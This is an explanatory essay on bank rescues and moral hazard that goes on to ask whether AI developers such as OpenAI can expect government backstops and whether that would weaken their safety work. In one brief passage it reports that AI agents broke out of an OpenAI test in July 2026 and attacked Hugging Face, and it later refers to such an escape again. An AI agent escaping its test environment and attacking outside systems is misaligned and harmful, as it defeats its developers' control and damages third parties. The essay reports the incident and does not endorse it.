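Two cases from June 2017 had different results under the same European rules. When the Spanish bank Banco Popular ran out of cash, the EU's resolution authority wiped out its shareholders and subordinated bondholders overnight and sold it to Santander for one euro. Depositors and senior creditors lost nothing, and no public money was needed. Later that month, the authority decided that two failing banks in the Veneto region were not important enough for European resolution. Italy dealt with them under its own insolvency law, spending about €5 billion and offering up to €12 billion more in guarantees. Santander's willingness to buy probably made the Spanish case easier than most.

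### Terms that fall on owners and managers

A threat to impose harsh terms in a rescue is easier to carry out than a threat to refuse one. Taking 20 from the owners instead of 5 moves 15 from them to taxpayers and leaves the total cost at 40, so the authority loses nothing by carrying out its threat. Voters also tend to approve of harsh terms. Officials may still soften them out of concern for the owners' stake or about stigma.

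The Dodd-Frank Act includes terms of this kind for large financial firms that go through its resolution procedure. Shareholders must bear losses first, the FDIC must remove the managers responsible for the failure, and it may recover pay they received in the previous two years.

AIG faced such terms before the Act. In exchange for its loan, the government took a claim to almost 80% of the company. A large shareholder sued, and Bernanke gave his testimony at the trial. In 2015 the judge ruled that the Fed had no authority to take the shares, but awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out the claim in 2017, ruling that the shareholder had no right to bring it. The terms survived, but the years of litigation may discourage officials from imposing harsh terms in later rescues.

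The main limit on harsh terms is that an authority cannot take more than the owners have. In the put-option example, the owners took the risk even though they lost everything in the bad outcome. Deterring a thinly capitalised firm with poor prospects requires a measure that also imposes losses on its lenders, as bail-in does, or claws back past pay from the people who chose the risk.

### Letting the worst bank fail

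All of these devices work poorly in a general crisis, when a government cannot close every troubled bank. In *Let the Worst One Fail*, Philippon and Wang (2023) assume that a government cannot refuse a bailout that is worthwhile once the crisis has come, and they look for incentives in how it chooses which banks to save.

Suppose a crisis hits two similar banks. If both fail, society loses 200. If only one fails, the survivor takes over most of its business and society loses 35. Rescuing a bank costs 40, so rescuing both costs 80, while rescuing one and letting the other fail costs 75 (40 + 35). The authority therefore prefers to rescue only one, even without having promised to do so.

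Now suppose a risky bank earns an extra 0.5 a year but comes out of the crisis in visibly worse shape. As before, owners lose 5 if the authority rescues them and 20 if it does not. The table shows what owners expect to lose each year, after subtracting the extra profit.

| Whom the authority rescues | Careful owners lose | Risky owners lose |
|---|---|---|
| Both banks | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| One bank, chosen by coin toss | 1.25 | 0.75 |
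| The healthier bank, when the rival is careful | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| The healthier bank, when the rival is risky | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If the authority rescues both banks, or picks one by tossing a coin, owners gain from taking risks because nothing they do affects their chance of rescue. If it rescues the healthier bank, tossing a coin only when the two are equally healthy, owners do better by being cautious whatever the rival does. The threat not to rescue the weaker bank is believable because the authority planned to rescue one of them anyway and loses nothing by choosing the healthier one.

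Ranking also reverses the incentive in Farhi and Tirole's model, since a bank does best by being the only careful one, with an expected loss of 0.5. The authority does not need to know how bad the crisis is or whether the banks could have foreseen it, because a shock that hits both equally does not change their ranking.

Philippon and Wang find that their mechanism can remove moral hazard entirely, and that the authority may close the weakest banks by merging them into others. They report that it still performs well when banks differ in size and in their links to others, or can only partly replace each other. However, the authority must be able to direct money to particular banks. A central bank that can help only by making credit cheap for everyone cannot vary its help according to a bank's rank, so the mechanism fails in the situation that Farhi and Tirole describe.

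Collusion can also defeat the measure. If both banks take the risk, each expects to lose 0.75 a year, compared with 1.25 if both are careful. A bank that secretly returned to caution would expect to lose only 0.5 a year until its rival noticed. Both would then be careful again, and each would go back to an expected loss of 1.25. Two banks that can watch each other's lending could probably keep colluding without discussing it, but twenty would find it much harder, since any of them might defect.

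The mechanism also fails if one bank is irreplaceable, because both banks then know in advance which one the authority will rescue, and neither has a reason to compete. Suppose the failure of the larger bank would cost 200 even if the smaller one survived. The authority will rescue the larger bank in every crisis, so its owners take the risk. The authority will never rescue the smaller bank, whose failure costs 35. The smaller bank's owners also take the risk, because they expect to lose 2.0 a year if they are careful and 1.5 if they are not.

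When she discussed the paper at a European Central Bank conference, Michaela Pagel (2022) asked whether a government could persuade the public to accept the policy, since it gives money to the banks that need it least. She also pointed out that the individuals who choose a bank's investments may not lose much when the bank comes last. Another difficulty is that depositors can see the ranking too. Once the weakest bank has closed, they may run from the next weakest, so the authority would have to say at once how many banks it meant to close.

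### Credit Suisse, March 2023

The failure of Credit Suisse, the second-largest Swiss bank, in March 2023 tested several of these measures at once. The Swiss government's Expert Group on Banking Stability blamed the collapse on years of scandals, flawed strategies and poor profits, and on a loss of confidence that American bank failures accelerated that month.

On paper, Credit Suisse was well prepared to fail. According to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023), the Swiss bank regulator FINMA had given it full marks for resolution planning months before the crisis. FINMA had also asked the bank in the summer of 2022 to prepare to sell parts of its business, and later the whole of it. By March 2023 a restructuring plan was ready.

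On 15 March FINMA and the Swiss National Bank said that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements, and the central bank promised it cash. On Sunday 19 March the government announced that UBS, the largest Swiss bank, would take over Credit Suisse. The state agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses and to guarantee a further 100 billion francs of central bank loans. Credit Suisse drew 168 billion francs of emergency liquidity by the end of the month and repaid all of it, according to cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*.

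So the authorities had a resolution plan and chose not to use it. FINMA (2023) said the takeover was the fastest way to stabilise the situation and carried less risk. The Financial Stability Board reviewed the case later that year and concluded that resolution would have been possible but would also have needed state funds, as finews.asia's *FSB: Other Options Existed for Credit Suisse Takeover* reported. In the terms of the example, the plan had probably lowered the cost of a refusal, but not below the cost of a merger with a willing Swiss buyer. Nobody had converted the debts of a bank that size over a weekend, and officials who thought it might go wrong would have put the cost well above the planners' estimate.

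Switzerland had no ban on rescues. The government acted through an emergency ordinance, which also let the merger proceed without a vote by either bank's shareholders. In April the lower house of parliament voted against the 109 billion francs of guarantees, but the vote had no effect because a small parliamentary committee had already committed the money.

### The bonds and the bonuses

The rescue did impose losses, but in an unexpected order. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write down to zero about 16.5 billion francs of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which pay high interest because the issuer or regulator can write them off in a crisis. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before any bondholder loses anything, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs. Holders of Credit Suisse's ordinary bail-in bonds, which the unused plan would have converted into shares, lost nothing.

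The Swiss Times' *FINMA wants new instruments after CS crisis* reported that Alain Girard, who headed FINMA's resolution work, said Credit Suisse's bonds had paid 9% in good times because investors risked losing everything in bad times. Investors replied that shareholders should have taken losses first. The day after the takeover, the EU's banking authorities announced that shareholders would take losses first in the cases they handled.

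Thousands of investors sued, and in October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court annulled the write-off. According to *The Swiss Federal Administrative Court Has Annulled FINMA's Decision* (Oberlin-Chiriaeva, 2025), the court found that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, so the contractual conditions for a write-off had not been met. FINMA had also relied on a clause that the government added to its emergency ordinance on the day of the takeover, and the court held that this clause violated property rights and the constitutional limits on emergency powers.

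FINMA and UBS appealed, and the Federal Supreme Court suspended the ruling in the meantime, so the bonds remain worthless, as Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains. The appeal was still open in late October 2026. In July 2026, an American appeals court ruled that Switzerland had acted as a regulator and was immune from a suit in New York, but investors are also pursuing arbitration under investment treaties, according to SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*.

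The Supreme Court has sided with the government in two other cases. It rejected a shareholder's claim for damages, and its written reasons, published in September 2026, found that the conditions for emergency law had been met, though according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) the judgment left some questions open. The same month, it upheld the finance ministry's cancellation of bonuses. The ministry had cancelled all outstanding bonuses for the bank's executive board, half for the managers one level down and a quarter for the level below that. A lower court had ruled that the ministry could only delay payment. The Supreme Court held that a delay would still let the bankers profit from state aid and would create "perverse incentives", according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*.

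The bonus cuts rested on an older law than the bond write-off did. Parliament had passed Article 10a of the Banking Act years before the crisis, as part of its too-big-to-fail rules. The article requires the government to restrict pay when a systemic bank takes state aid, and the bankers' contracts included a warning about it. The power to write off the bonds came from a clause that was only a few hours old when it was used. Owners and lenders can respond only to terms they can foresee, so the older rule was the better commitment device, and it was also easier to defend in court.

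The cut was a weak deterrent. According to cash.ch, the affected bankers lost 68,000 francs on average, about 5% of the roughly 1.4 million francs in cash pay they kept from their last year. A small chance of losing that much would hardly change the behavior of a banker who stood to earn a large bonus.

In March 2023 the authorities abandoned the resolution plan, and with it the threat to shareholders and ordinary bail-in bondholders. The cut in managers' pay remained in force, as has the loss to AT1 holders so far, pending the appeal. If the Supreme Court restores the annulment, officials in the next crisis will know that improvised harsh terms can cost billions years later, and they may choose gentler ones. A ruling for FINMA would make AT1 bonds riskier and give their buyers more reason to watch the bank.

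The takeover also looks much like Philippon and Wang's tournament, since the state supported the stronger of two large banks and let it absorb the weaker one. But the tournament cannot be repeated, because UBS now has no domestic rival of its size and is therefore the irreplaceable firm for which the mechanism fails.

### Swiss rules in late 2026

The government's main response is to require more capital. UBS must now fund its foreign subsidiaries with hard capital (ordinary equity) worth about 45% of their value and may cover roughly another 15% with AT1 bonds. If the parent bank carries a subsidiary at 100 and has to sell it for 40 in a crisis, it loses 60. With 45 of hard capital behind the subsidiary, the remaining 15 comes out of the capital that supports the Swiss business. With 90, the parent can absorb the loss and survive. Requiring more capital therefore makes UBS's owners bear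 more of the loss, so a failure costs everyone else less.

The government asked for 100%. On 23 September 2026 the upper house voted 29 to 16 for 90%, which UBS says would require it to hold about $16 billion in extra capital. Bloomberg's *UBS Vows to Keep Fighting Swiss Capital Push After Vote Defeat* reports that the bank had backed a plan relying much more on AT1 bonds. In November the lower house's economic committee also chose 90%, by 13 to 12. It declined for now to add a rule that would stop dividends, share buybacks and top managers' bonuses whenever a bank fell short of the hard-capital requirement, according to Moneycab's *Kommission will fast so strenge UBS-Kapitalregeln wie der Bundesrat*. The full lower house is due to take up the bill on 16 December, and voters may make the final decision in a referendum.

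In July 2026 staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission told UBS that they would not recommend enforcement action over its crisis plans. PYMNTS's *SEC Clears Path for UBS Crisis Resolution Plans* (2026) describes this as removing a possible legal obstacle. On 25 November FINMA announced that a bail-in of UBS was feasible in principle. It would convert only the parent company's debts, so that the rest of the group could carry on. FINMA also wants firm legal powers to order a sale of the whole bank or a gradual exit through partial sales, so that officials could choose among these options in a crisis without emergency law.

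FINMA attached a condition to its approval, saying that the bail-in would also need extensive liquidity support from the state, according to cash.ch's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS*. Shareholders and bondholders would bear the losses, while public loans would replace the money that frightened depositors and lenders withdrew. It is less clear whether the authorities would go through with this plan. In 2023 they preferred to have UBS take over Credit Suisse, but no other large Swiss bank is left to take over UBS, as the expert group warned in finews.asia's *Financial Market Experts Want Finma to Have More Power*. The lack of a domestic buyer makes a bail-in more likely than it was for Credit Suisse, but it would also make a failed bail-in much more damaging.

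## What public support AI developers have reason to expect

Swiss officials at least know which procedure they would use if UBS failed. The United States has no such procedure for developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No official has promised to rescue a developer, so developers' expectations depend on what officials have said, what the government has done for firms around them, and how much damage a failure would do.

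People in this debate use the word "backstop" for three different kinds of support.

| Backstop | Loss the state would bear | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | A developer or its suppliers cannot repay what they borrowed for chips and data centres | Lenders, and owners through cheaper loans |
| Accident losses | An AI system does more damage than its developer can or must pay for | Victims, and owners if the state limits their liability |
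| Continued service | A developer can no longer afford to run a model that the government or vital industries need | Users, and possibly the developer |

Rescuing a bank's depositors provides the first and third kinds of support together, because deposits are both the bank's funding and one of its main services. The two can be separated for an AI developer, because another company could keep a failed developer's model running while the lenders who paid for its data centres lost their money.

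### Guarantees for chips and data centres

In late 2025 OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $20 billion and planned to commit roughly $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years, according to CIOL (2025). On 5 November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments could help to pay for chips. She described the government's role as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to the transcript in *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." She also said nothing was under way.

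Friar said a guarantee would make loans cheaper and let the company borrow more relative to its own money. As with a guaranteed bank, the owners would then have less of their own money at risk, and taxpayers would bear more of any loss.

Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*).

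The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He explained that the country had at least five major companies with leading models, and "If one fails, others will take its place" (*Sam Altman says he doesn't want the government to bail out OpenAI*).

This is better than a bare promise because it explains why the government would not want to break its word. Refusing a rescue does little harm when rivals can take over the failed firm's customers, as in Philippon and Wang's model. But Sacks's reason applies only to a developer that fails alone. If investors stopped funding all five developers at once, no healthy rival would be left, and Acharya and Yorulmazer expect a rescue in that situation.

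On 6 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also ruled out guarantees for the company's data centres. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote. But he remained open to government-owned computing centres and to loan guarantees for American chip factories.

OpenAI had already asked for other kinds of help. In March 2025 it urged the White House to offer tax credits and loans to companies building AI infrastructure. That October it asked for a chipmaking tax credit to be extended to the rest of the AI supply chain. *OpenAI's Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble* (Harikrishnan, 2025) puts the credit at 35%. Such a credit is worth 35 on equipment costing 100 whether or not the investment succeeds, so it encourages risky projects less than a guarantee would.

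Senator Elizabeth Warren treated all these requests as one campaign. In a letter of 29 January 2026 she accused OpenAI of preparing the ground for government guarantees and of "privatizing profits and socializing losses". She asked Altman to explain by 13 February when the company would seek a bailout. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), published by her office, adds that the White House never answered her November 2025 letter about its own plans. Warren called loan guarantees important tools but objected to using them to enrich executives and investors while taxpayers carried the risk.

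### Public shareholdings and easier rules

The government can also become a part owner. In 2025 the Trump administration took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. According to Horowitz, a columnist who opposes the idea, the president suggested in November 2026 taking a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI.

Buying shares in a healthy firm is not a bailout by Block's definition, but it can lead people to expect one, because a government that owns shares loses money and is embarrassed if the firm fails. Jason Furman, who advised President Obama during the 2008 crisis, worries that talk of public stakes "implies that if things turn south, the government would be there".

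In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer apply Block's idea of a covert bailout to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which spends no public money on AI companies. The Senate passed the bill in November 2026 and sent it to the House. It would let utilities build new power stations and transmission lines for data centres after getting "reasonable financial assurances" of recovering the cost from the data centre's owner or operator. That owner is often a shell company with few assets, so if the project failed, the utility's other customers could end up paying.

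Their argument shows how the public could bear losses without a vote on a bailout. But Block's category covers help for firms in distress, and Congress had other reasons to speed up power projects. A weak assurance would protect a developer's owners only if the contracts they had signed let them walk away from the shell company.

### Who pays for an accident

Altman had discussed a different backstop less than three weeks before Friar spoke. On 17 October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies, as it does nuclear power plants. Altman said that when something gets big enough, the government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", according to the transcript of *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* on Conversations with Tyler. He expected AI to become that big, but he neither expected nor wanted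 the government to write the insurance policies.

It is unclear which losses Altman had in mind. Cowen had asked about accidents, but Altman's examples were financial crises and insurance companies in trouble, so a lender could reasonably have taken him to mean that the government would rescue a large AI industry that ran out of money. According to CIOL's summary, his post of 6 November limited the idea to catastrophes that only a government could deal with, such as a huge cyberattack. This later explanation fits Cowen's question better than it fits Altman's own examples.

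He was also predicting public insurance rather than asking for a law like the Price-Anderson Act.

The issue became more pressing in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the labs wanted the government to relieve them of liability, and "we will not do that". Pringle (2026), in *Scott Bessent*, reports that Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the attack and accused the labs of seeking a "liability shield" the week before.

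Without a liability shield, a developer is still liable only up to what it owns. If a company with 50 of assets and no other debts did 200 of damage, its victims could recover at most 50 from it. Bessent did not say who would bear the other 150. The government could keep its promise and still face pressure to compensate the victims, and the company's owners would lose nothing more.

### The step of 12 November 2026

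Seven weeks after Bessent's interview, the White House AI task force, which Trump had set up in late September, recommended that regulators go easier on companies over cyber incidents. Accounts of the meeting differ on which companies would benefit.

Most reports describe relief for the victims of attacks. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller reports that the task force urged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says officials hoped that critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, would report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

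Bloomberg, however, quoted an unnamed official who presented the step as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. According to Shorouk News' Arabic version of the story, *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the limits on liability would last 12 months and might be extended. A month earlier, the same task force had warned developers that they must report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences.

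Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer go further and write that the measure would protect developers from damages after incidents like the one at Hugging Face. This seems too strong. Geller quotes the task force as referring to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes a hacked company better than the developer of the AI that hacked it. The task force was also advising regulators, and victims can still sue when regulators hold back.

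According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the task force wanted at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. A developer that promptly reported an escape by its own agents could argue that it qualified, but at most it could expect to avoid a fine, which is far less than the shield that Bessent refused.

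### Dependence on a few models

The government has done most to create an expectation of continued service. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering defence and intelligence agencies to adopt leading AI models "without delay" and barring suppliers from switching off systems that troops depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

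A rule against switching off an AI system works only while the developer can pay for electricity, computers and staff. If the developer went bankrupt, the Pentagon would have to pay it to continue, find another company to run the model, or replace the model. As agencies build more military software around one model, replacing it would take longer and the government would pay more to avoid a gap in service.

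Civilian industries could come to depend on AI in the same way. In August 2026 a report recommended that the government classify AI as critical infrastructure, with the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of protecting models and data centres. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes the benefits as federal services, tools and resources, none of which is a financial guarantee. But the classification would make it harder for officials to argue later that a large developer's failure did not matter.

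Officials could protect users of a model without protecting its owners, as bank resolution tries to do. A model is a set of files that another company could run if it had suitable chips and the legal right to use them. Shareholders could then lose everything while the service continued. Without a procedure agreed beforehand, though, officials who needed the model working the next morning might find it simpler to pay the existing company. Sacks's point about competition also applies, since agencies that can switch between several developers have less reason to save any one of them.

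### Why lenders may be right to doubt a rescue

Furman rejected the idea of a rescue for OpenAI in December 2025. He said AI companies are "not banks" and are "not too big to fail". He saw nothing in AI like the bank runs of 2008, and compared the boom to the dot-com bubble, which ended in a shallow recession. Furman advises OpenAI part-time on labour issues, though his opposition to a rescue hardly favours the company.

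Part of his case has since weakened. He argued that technology shares made up a much smaller part of household wealth than housing did before 2008. JPMorgan estimated that by November 2026 AI-linked companies accounted for nearly half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies (Common Dreams, 2026). A crash in their shares would therefore hit household wealth harder than he assumed.

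Furman discussed the risks again on 12 November 2026 with fellow economists Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reports that they expected a crash to hurt Americans mainly by making shareholders poorer and so less willing to spend. Furman estimated that about 75% of data-centre investment is spent on imports, which means that much of the damage from halting construction would fall on Taiwan and South Korea. He also noted that falls in share prices alone rarely cause recessions. Bernstein was more worried about borrowing that outsiders cannot see.

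In October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). His remark is weak evidence about what he would do in a crisis, because technology shares were falling around the world that week and a Treasury Secretary would have wanted to sound calm whatever he believed.

Market prices are better evidence. Lenders can insure against a borrower's default with credit default swaps. Horowitz, citing Reuters, writes that in late 2026 the price for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI and has about $50 billion of debt, reached 1,314 basis points, or about $13 a year to insure $100 of debt. The price for Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, reached a record.

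The earlier formula for credit spreads gives a rough reading of the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt. If lenders would lose 60% in a default and expected no rescue, the price would imply a 22% chance of default each year. If they put the chance of rescue at 75%, it would imply an 88% chance each year that CoreWeave would fail without help. Both figures are too high because insurers also charge extra for bearing the risk, but lenders clearly do not count on the state to save CoreWeave.

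These prices are weaker evidence about developers, because CoreWeave and Oracle supply computing power, and an authority might let a supplier's lenders lose money while keeping a model in service. Google's models belong to Alphabet, which had $265.1 billion in cash and securities in the autumn of 2026 and could cover large losses itself. The question of a rescue matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no parent of that size.

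An OpenAI failure could still spread to other firms. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* quotes Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, who pointed out in December 2025 that lenders hold chips as collateral for billions of dollars of loans. If OpenAI stumbled and demand for chips fell, the chips would lose value just as the loans were going bad. Singh nevertheless doubted that the government would step in.

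The links between companies have become clearer since then. Horowitz cites an IMF count of fourteen deals since 2023 that tied about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt to $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Nvidia reported guarantees that could cost it up to $118 billion. A crisis at one of these companies could therefore weaken the others, which the government would be relying on to replace it.

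### The president's intervention at Nvidia

On 12 November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Nvidia had lost $1.5 trillion of market value in under two weeks, and it recovered $952 billion on the day Huang returned, when its shares rose by 31%.

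Common Dreams quotes Zachary Basu of Axios, who called this "a de facto bailout of the AI industry", and a source who told Axios that people around the president had thought of it that way. It was not a bailout by the definition used here, because Nvidia was in no danger of failing, having just earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, and the government provided no money.

The episode is better evidence of Trump's motives than of what the government would pay. It showed that he would intervene quickly in a private company when AI shares fell, and Horowitz reports that Pentagon officials discussed pressing the board by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry. But calling directors costs the Treasury nothing, while saving a developer that cannot pay its debts might cost tens of billions of dollars. Trump also had personal reasons to act, because Huang is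 a friend and Trump owned Nvidia shares. A developer run by one of his critics could not expect the same treatment.

The intervention also differed from the usual bank rescue because the gains went straight to shareholders. If investors concluded that the president would protect share prices, they would expect more support than the financing backstop Friar described, which mainly protects lenders.

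National security also gives later presidents a reason to act. Friar called AI "almost a national strategic asset" and mentioned competition with China. That argument supports keeping American models available, which is the aim of NSPM-11, but it does not show that the country needs any particular company or its current owners. The case for rescuing a particular company would be much stronger if the number of leading American developers fell from five to one or two.

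### What Congress would allow

A large rescue would probably need money from Congress. Krugman predicted on 12 November that if a crash came within two years, the White House and Congress would not agree on any tax or spending response. Furman declined to guess what Trump would do but recalled how aggressively he had acted during the pandemic.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 made disagreement more likely, because from January 2027 Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. After Huang's return, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that taxpayers would not bail out the technology companies' owners, "Not tomorrow. Not next year. Not ever."

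Two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, had already drafted a resolution against AI bailouts but had not introduced it when *The American Prospect* revealed its text on 28 October, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Casar wanted a vote early in the new Congress. The resolution would be non-binding, so it could signal the House's opposition to a rescue but not prevent one.

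Opposition in Congress can also fade quickly. In September 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue, share prices plunged, and the House passed an amended version four days later.

The draft says Congress "must refuse to provide any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies facing collapse because of stress in the AI market, or to financial institutions that had lent to them. Congress would find it easier to let one developer fail, provided others could serve its customers, than to refuse help to banks or insurers brought down by data-centre loans. In the second case, the government would face the kind of crisis in which it has rescued firms before.

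## Whether an expected backstop would make AI developers less careful

A developer that expects public support will not necessarily neglect safety. Banks take financial risks, and a rescue covers financial losses. An AI developer can also do harm that never reaches its accounts, and it may spend too little on safety for reasons that have nothing to do with the government. The argument that a backstop makes developers less careful needs four premises:

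1. Developers expect public support if things go badly.
2. The support would cover losses that safety work could have prevented.
3. It would protect the people who decide how much safety work to do.
4. Those people would do less of it as a result.

### An invented accident

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer's AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does 1,000 of harm. A safety measure, such as longer testing before release, would cut the chance to 0.5%. The developer has only 200 to lose in an accident, and would expect to lose only 50 if it expected a rescue.

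The measure is worth 5 a year to society (0.5% of 1,000). It is worth 1 to a developer that expects no rescue and 0.25 to one that is sure of a rescue. The table shows what each would do at different prices.

| Yearly cost of the measure | Worth it to society? | Developer expecting no rescue | Developer expecting a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | Adopts it | Adopts it |
| 0.5 | Yes | Adopts it | Skips it |
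| 3 | Yes | Skips it | Skips it |
| 6 | No | Skips it | Skips it |

The rescue changes the decision only if the measure costs between 0.25 and 1. If it costs between 1 and 5, the developer skips it with or without a rescue, because it cannot lose more than 200 however much harm it does. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause, so liability only partly deters it. Limited assets reduce the measure's value to the developer by 4, and the rescue reduces it by another 0.75.

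A richer developer with 1,000 to lose would instead value the measure at 5. If it expected a backstop to limit its loss to 50, it would value the measure at only 0.25, and the whole drop of 4.75 would come from the backstop. Expecting protection therefore reduces care most at firms that could have paid for their accidents. Such firms seldom need rescuing, so their protection would have to come from a law that limits their liability.

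Compensating the victims, by contrast, need not make the developer less careful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a legal study of AI accidents that cross borders, warns that state-backed compensation could leave profits private while the public bears the losses. But in the illustration, the state could pay victims the 800 that the developer cannot, and the developer would still lose 200 and still value the measure at 1. Compensation makes the developer less careful only if the state also lets it keep some of the 200.

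### Which developers could pay

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined several reasons why developers might take too little care, and which of them insurance could correct. He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that would gain if legislators followed his advice and required developers to buy insurance. He finished the research before he joined the company, which did not fund it.

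He asked whether each developer could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Small start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors, who could just as easily pull out after an accident. These judgments rest on the companies' finances in mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become much larger since.

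Trout concluded that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem. He had argued the opposite a year earlier and says the result surprised him. However, his conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion figure, which measures the losses insurers can bear, not the harm AI might do. His later article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI system helped someone cause a disaster on that scale, every developer would be judgment-proof, including Alphabet.

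Evidence from other industries suggests that firms respond to this limit on what they can lose. Trout points to studies of environmental damage, including one by Judson Boomhower (2019) on oil and gas producers in Texas. After the state required producers to carry insurance, which kept them from escaping liability through bankruptcy, small firms' environmental record improved.

### How firmly developers must expect support

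Officials have refused to promise AI developers a rescue but have given them reasons to hope for one. Weeks after David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, he wrote that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession", according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*.

If a developer in the illustration puts the chance of a rescue at p, it values the safety measure at 1 − 0.75p. At a 20% chance, that value is 0.85, so a small chance of rescue affects few decisions.

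Trout discusses the hope of a government backstop as charity hazard, which is moral hazard caused by expected public relief rather than by insurance a firm has bought. He argues that it requires a catastrophe large enough to force an emergency response, and a government that thinks the industry important enough to the economy or national security to prop up afterwards. He considers the first condition met until experts can rule out more of the worst risks, and thinks the second is becoming more likely. But the second condition concerns the industry as a whole, so the government could still let a developer with strong rivals fail.

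The government might also relieve a developer without bailing it out, by containing the damage at public expense, helping the victims, or giving the developer generous contracts while it recovered. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found little relief of this kind, although the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency services.

He also notes that a bailout and a public backlash partly exclude each other. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry faced public anger and stricter regulation. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. A developer that expected a 60% chance of losing its 200 in a backlash, and a rescue otherwise, would value the safety measure at 0.7.

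A backlash only partly rules out a backstop, because officials can punish some people and protect others. They might close a developer after an accident but pay off its lenders and hand its model to a rival. The nuclear industry faced a backlash after Three Mile Island, but Congress kept the cap on its liability.

### Borrowing and the pace of development

A guarantee for data-centre loans would not pay for accidents, so it would not directly reduce the value of safety work. But it would make loans cheaper, which would let a developer buy more computing power and move faster.

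Speed can be dangerous even if a developer does as much safety work as before. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate AI engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. In the model, danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up, and each extra month of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 8%.

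In Gan's model, a developer's gain in safety knowledge depends on time and on the share of its computing power that it gives to safety research, not on the total. A developer that doubled its computing power and split it the same way would advance capability about 1.4 times as fast at any given stage but learn about safety no faster, so it would reach each dangerous stage knowing less about safety. The model has no lenders or guarantees, so applying it to a financing backstop is an inference.

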